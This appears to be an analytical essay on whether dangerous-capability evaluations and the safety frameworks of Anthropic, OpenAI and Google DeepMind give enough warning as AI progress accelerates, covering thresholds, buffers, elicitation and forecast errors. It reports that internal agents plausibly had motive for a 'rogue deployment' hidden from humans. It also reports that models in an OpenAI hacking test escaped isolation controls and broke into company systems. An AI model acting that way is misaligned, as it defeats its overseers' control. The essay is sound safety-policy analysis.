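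Compounding barely shortens the warning from a nearby precursor but cuts the warning from a distant one by about a quarter. This is awkward for developers, because choosing an easier precursor is the obvious way to get more warning when progress speeds up. Nobody knows whether the pace will keep doubling, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

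### Signs that come late

The delay in the formula can be much longer than the time it takes to run a test, partly because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an unreleased model, Model 2. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Someone who could test only Mythos 5 would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models already were.

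That report covered events up to 15 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later. At the doubled pace, models would have covered the 0.3 units in the worked example before then.

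How much the delay matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a released model, holding the model back gives the developer more time to add safeguards. If the danger is what the model might do inside the company, it begins before any outsider can test the model. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Such access is the most direct way to shorten the delay, but Lorica reports that METR didn't have unrestricted access to unreleased models in the later investigation at Anthropic.

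Public measurements can also lag behind released models. METR's chart of time horizons ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and the next measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on 20 November. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would have gone through almost two doublings in between. METR may have known more than it published, but if a warning sign had appeared two doublings before a danger, anyone relying on the chart could have missed it until the danger had nearly arrived.

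#### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can also miss a capability because of poor *elicitation*, the work of bringing out what a model can do, for instance if they give the model poor tools or instructions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) noted that its tests of early agents built on GPT-4 and Claude did not set an upper limit on the risk from those models, since other people could build better tools around them. The paper recommended judging a planned model by the most powerful agents that anyone might make from it.

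If weak elicitation makes a model look 0.1 units less able than it is, the model will seem to solve the precursor about two months late (0.1 / 0.55 years). An error of that size uses up a third of the lead from a precursor 0.3 units away, whatever the pace of progress. It reduces the real warning only if people who might misuse the model get more out of it than the evaluators do. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing tools for each model on a small set of practice tasks and checking that the model had enough tokens.

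#### Uneven releases

Models improve in steps, so a single release can pass both the precursor and the dangerous task. If releases come at regular intervals that are unrelated to the position of the tasks, the chance of this is

Chance of no warning = 1 − distance / gain per release

or zero if the gain is smaller than the distance. With a release every six months at the old pace, each one gains 0.275 units, and at least one model will land between two tasks that are 0.3 units apart. At twice the pace, each release gains 0.55 units, and there is a 45% chance that none will. More frequent testing can't help an outsider here, because there is no model in between to test. A developer can avoid the problem by testing checkpoints during training.

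Actual releases can bring jumps this large. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours compared with about five. That is more than one doubling, although both estimates are noisy. A precursor half as long as the dangerous task could easily have given no warning, because the same release could have been the first to complete both.

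### How accurate published forecasts have been

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came close to forecasting dangerous capabilities. They compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models, then used one to predict future scores on benchmarks for software work (SWE-bench Verified), hacking (Cybench) and machine-learning research (RE-Bench). That method extends the trend in models' chat ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two answers, and predicts a benchmark score from the rating.

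Pimpale and colleagues predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with weak elicitation would score 54%. Anthropic had reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was probably about six points too high. They had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method left out gains from giving models more computing power at answer time. Still, the forecast was good for one made almost a year ahead. The two predictions differ by 33 points, so a forecaster has to know a lot about elicitation as well as about the models.

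Cotra's first forecast of METR's time horizon was too low, and her second was too high. In January 2026, she extended the past trend, allowed for some recent acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6 in February, she raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. By November, the best models could do about a week's work, or roughly 40 hours. At the latest doubling time, that would grow to about 52 hours by the end of the year. The table converts the errors into months at that doubling time.

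| Forecast | Prediction | Result | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | 87% on SWE-bench Verified | about 81% | 6 points too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | about 52 hours, extrapolated | 4 months too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours | about 52 hours, extrapolated | at least 3 months too fast |

METR changed its tasks during the year, so the last two errors are approximate. They still indicate how wrong an informed forecaster can be over less than a year, on a measure with a steady trend and no obvious wall. An error of four months is more than half of the six-and-a-half-month lead in the worked example. AISI's chief executive also expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

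Forecasts have been much less accurate when the tests differ from the real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' own, a difference of about two years of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict, so the difference has been widening.

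For dangerous capabilities, an error in this direction would mean more false alarms and more time to prepare. But counting on the extra time for every danger would be risky. Everyday research work is often vague and hard to check, whereas someone breaking into a computer system usually finds out at once whether a step has worked. Hacking may therefore follow the trend on METR's tasks more closely than office work does, so a precursor for it should be further from the dangerous task.

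## What developers' safety policies assume about gradual progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy setting out which AI capabilities the company considers dangerous, when it will test for them and how it will respond if a model has one. All three work best if models approach these capabilities in small steps. Google DeepMind has stated this assumption most explicitly.

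### Approximate continuity

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume what they call approximate continuity. They expect no "large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. AI progress doesn't look so discontinuous to them that a single step could lead from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. If it were, they think they would very likely fail to foresee some major problem.

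The developers' safety plan depends on gradual progress. If progress is gradual, they can test safety methods on current models and correct mistakes as better models reveal them. They can also limit their planning to capabilities that could plausibly appear over "the next several scales" and leave more powerful systems for later.

The best support for the assumption of gradual progress comes from experiments that plot ability against an input. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, ability rose steadily with training compute, though only in small models. Charts of capability against release dates are weaker evidence, because they don't show how much computing power or research went into each model. The rarity of large jumps in past technologies also supports the assumption.

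Approximate continuity is an assumption about general capability, so it rules out only a large jump across most skills at once. It allows abrupt thresholds on single tasks, and even a wall in one narrow skill. For example, a model can go from failing a dangerous task to completing it in one release while its general capability rises by the usual amount. A safety team that expects gradual progress on one particular attack therefore assumes more than Shah and colleagues do.

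They also don't assume any limit on how fast capabilities grow in calendar time, because AI may do much of the research. If inputs grow twice as fast, models still pass through every intermediate level but spend half as long at each. A developer could see every warning sign and still not have time to act on it. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI may have to take on more of the safety work in that case.

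### How the intervals and buffers were meant to work

Early policies had fixed testing intervals. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's first policy also had a sixfold buffer, meaning that an alert should come while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. In October 2024, the company set its testing interval at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements.

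Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate,

Months to grow by a factor of F = 12 × log F / log 9

The table combines a fourfold testing interval with a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert level in one test, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase. That leaves only a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4) before the dangerous level.

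| | Ninefold a year | Twice that pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| From one test to the next | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| From alert level to dangerous level | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Left after the worst-case delay | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Testing at fixed intervals of effective compute at least guarantees a test inside the buffer, however fast progress is. With fixed calendar intervals, a model could cross the whole buffer between two tests, because effective compute grows threefold in six months at the slower pace and ninefold at the faster one.

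If there is a wall, neither interval helps much. If getting past it takes a new idea, a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute can't be used to estimate how close developers are to getting past it.

### The policies in force in late 2026

The current versions are Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None has a fixed compute interval.

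| | When the company tests or reports | Warning level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | None at a stated distance | Stronger protections and a published risk analysis, with a commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | Every frontier model before external release, and updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" | "High", which is below "Critical" | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical, or else "halt further development" |
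| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions with "material increases in performance" | "Alert thresholds", with a "safety buffer" of no stated size | An expert assessment and a "response plan", usually including safeguards |

All three companies now rely partly on noticing that a model has improved. Google DeepMind looks for improvement with general benchmarks, among other things. This works well if dangerous skills improve along with everything else. But a model that gains one missing skill can go from almost always failing a long task to often succeeding, while its general benchmark scores might hardly change. Testing every release avoids this problem, but it can come too late if the danger arises inside the company before release.

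#### How far below the danger the warning comes

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the thresholds. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover significant but less severe harm. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to misalignment, but not yet to hacking.

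If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, the response plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious. It could be dangerous while models are still below a wall, because they may set off one false alarm after another. A developer that raises the threshold each time could have no alert left when a model gets past the wall.

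OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are scores suggesting that a model may already have reached a dangerous level, so the real advance warning of the Critical level is the High level below it. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that these lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous each model was.

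OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes another safety margin. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This protects against uncertain test results but doesn't guarantee any time between the alert and the danger.

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) admits that, in its first year under the policy, it hadn't designed the tests in one field to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but warned that it might later need numerical predictions, which the July 2026 policy still doesn't include.

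One of Anthropic's thresholds can take effect before a model has the dangerous capability. It covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and Anthropic counts it as crossed if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A threshold based on expectations can give more warning than a test, but only if the forecast is accurate.

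### Hacking: from High to Critical

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Both definitions date from April 2025, but no OpenAI model reached either level until 2026.

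In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though new models could have High cybersecurity capabilities (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). On 23 January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said its models would soon reach High for the first time, according to CISO Marketplace's *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex Transforms Defensive Security* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's models had therefore been at High for less than six and a half months.

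OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The High threshold gave about as much warning as the six-and-a-half-month lead in the earlier worked example, but OpenAI did not finish preparing for Critical in that time. In its 2025 framework, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after the August alert, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described that revision as future work. The company paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and let other work continue.

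The release came 27 days after the alert. Under the warning-time formula, the alert gave no lead time, because Astra may already have been Critical when the alert came. Delaying the release reduced the risk of misuse, but not the risk from running Astra inside the company.

Models rated below Critical also posed that internal risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during tests of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. These models had a lower rating, since Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, wasn't involved. A developer that reserved its strongest internal controls for Critical models would have applied them too late.

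It is hard to say whether this history supports approximate continuity. Models passed through High first, as we would expect if progress consists of many small thresholds, but results on the UK's hardest simulated network jumped between two models. To check properly, we would need to know how much computing power and research effort went into each model, which developers usually keep secret.

High and Critical are also ranked without any measure of the distance between them, so a developer can't use the time from one to the other in one field to estimate the time in another. OpenAI was approaching High in biology by June 2025, about seven months before Altman's statement about hacking, but the Critical rating it announced in September 2026 was for hacking.

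### Biology: whether tests would catch a step change

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

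Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with this judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

His objection seems right about preparation. A negative result for the model Anthropic tested can't show how close the next one will be to the threshold. The two thresholds are also far apart, so a model could be much more useful than the lower one requires and still lack the judgement of a leading specialist. If that judgement depends on many skills that improve gradually, tests of those skills should show models getting closer, but if it depends on one skill that models lack, results could stay negative until a new model has it.

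Tests for this threshold are also hard to design. Evaluators can't have a model develop a new weapon, so they have to test it on harmless tasks or separate parts of the work. There are few specialists to compare the model with, and no past examples to show how hard it would be to make a weapon nobody has made yet.

The objection is weaker for release decisions. A developer that tests each new model thoroughly can discover a step change after it has happened and still withhold the model from the public. This only works if the tests are sensitive enough and the developer is ready to contain the model in the meantime.

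### Which measures work either way

Like the step-by-step scores described earlier, tests of component skills can show a steady trend if progress comes through small thresholds, or a single missing skill if there is a wall.

Safeguards that are ready before an alert also work for both small thresholds and large walls, because they don't depend on how long the warning lasts. Google DeepMind (2025) reports applying some protections before models reach critical levels. But its framework lets the company wait until a model reaches those levels to choose the specific measures, which could be too late after a jump. OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. This is a good rule for small thresholds, but if models have stayed below a wall for years, a crossing may not look likely until it happens.

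Outside access to unreleased models lets people beyond the company learn about a capability sooner, whether it emerged gradually or suddenly. Anthropic's policy requires an external review if a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and the company has left important information out of the public risk report. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can also request a review, but that review may stay private. Earlier and more regular access would be better. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises that company's framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

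Developers can also require a safety argument before they continue training, as OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes for every frontier reinforcement learning run. The company wouldn't have to predict when a capability will appear, but it would have to show that it could contain the model if it did. An argument that relies mainly on the last model having been harmless would again assume that progress comes in small steps.

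Other measures rely much more on thresholds being small, including fixed-size buffers, safeguards timed by extending a trend, and decisions to skip a full test because general scores have barely changed. These measures are still worth having, since much of the evidence suggests gradual progress on average, but they shouldn't be the only protection against a capability that could arrive in one step.

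### The costs of acting early

In response to Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The stricter rules also interrupted safety research, which OpenAI then gave priority access to secure systems.

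If the danger lies beyond a large wall, a developer could run safeguards for years before they are needed. To limit this, it can build and test a monitoring system now but use it only on its most capable models. OpenAI does something similar. During training and tests with tools, it requires its new monitoring only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Competition is a harder problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also considers its pause a competitive disadvantage and wants developers to adopt common thresholds.

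This is a good argument for shared rules, but it also weakens promises that companies make on their own. OpenAI's framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, the company's promised response to an alert may change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

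Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six because it found that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A rushed test may miss the capability it is meant to find, so testing more often doesn't always give earlier warning.

Restricting a model can also hurt people who would use it for defense. OpenAI argues that defenders have only a short time to find and fix security flaws before powerful hacking tools become widely available. Keeping Astra's strongest abilities from everyone would have wasted some of that time, and giving them to vetted testers first was a reasonable compromise.
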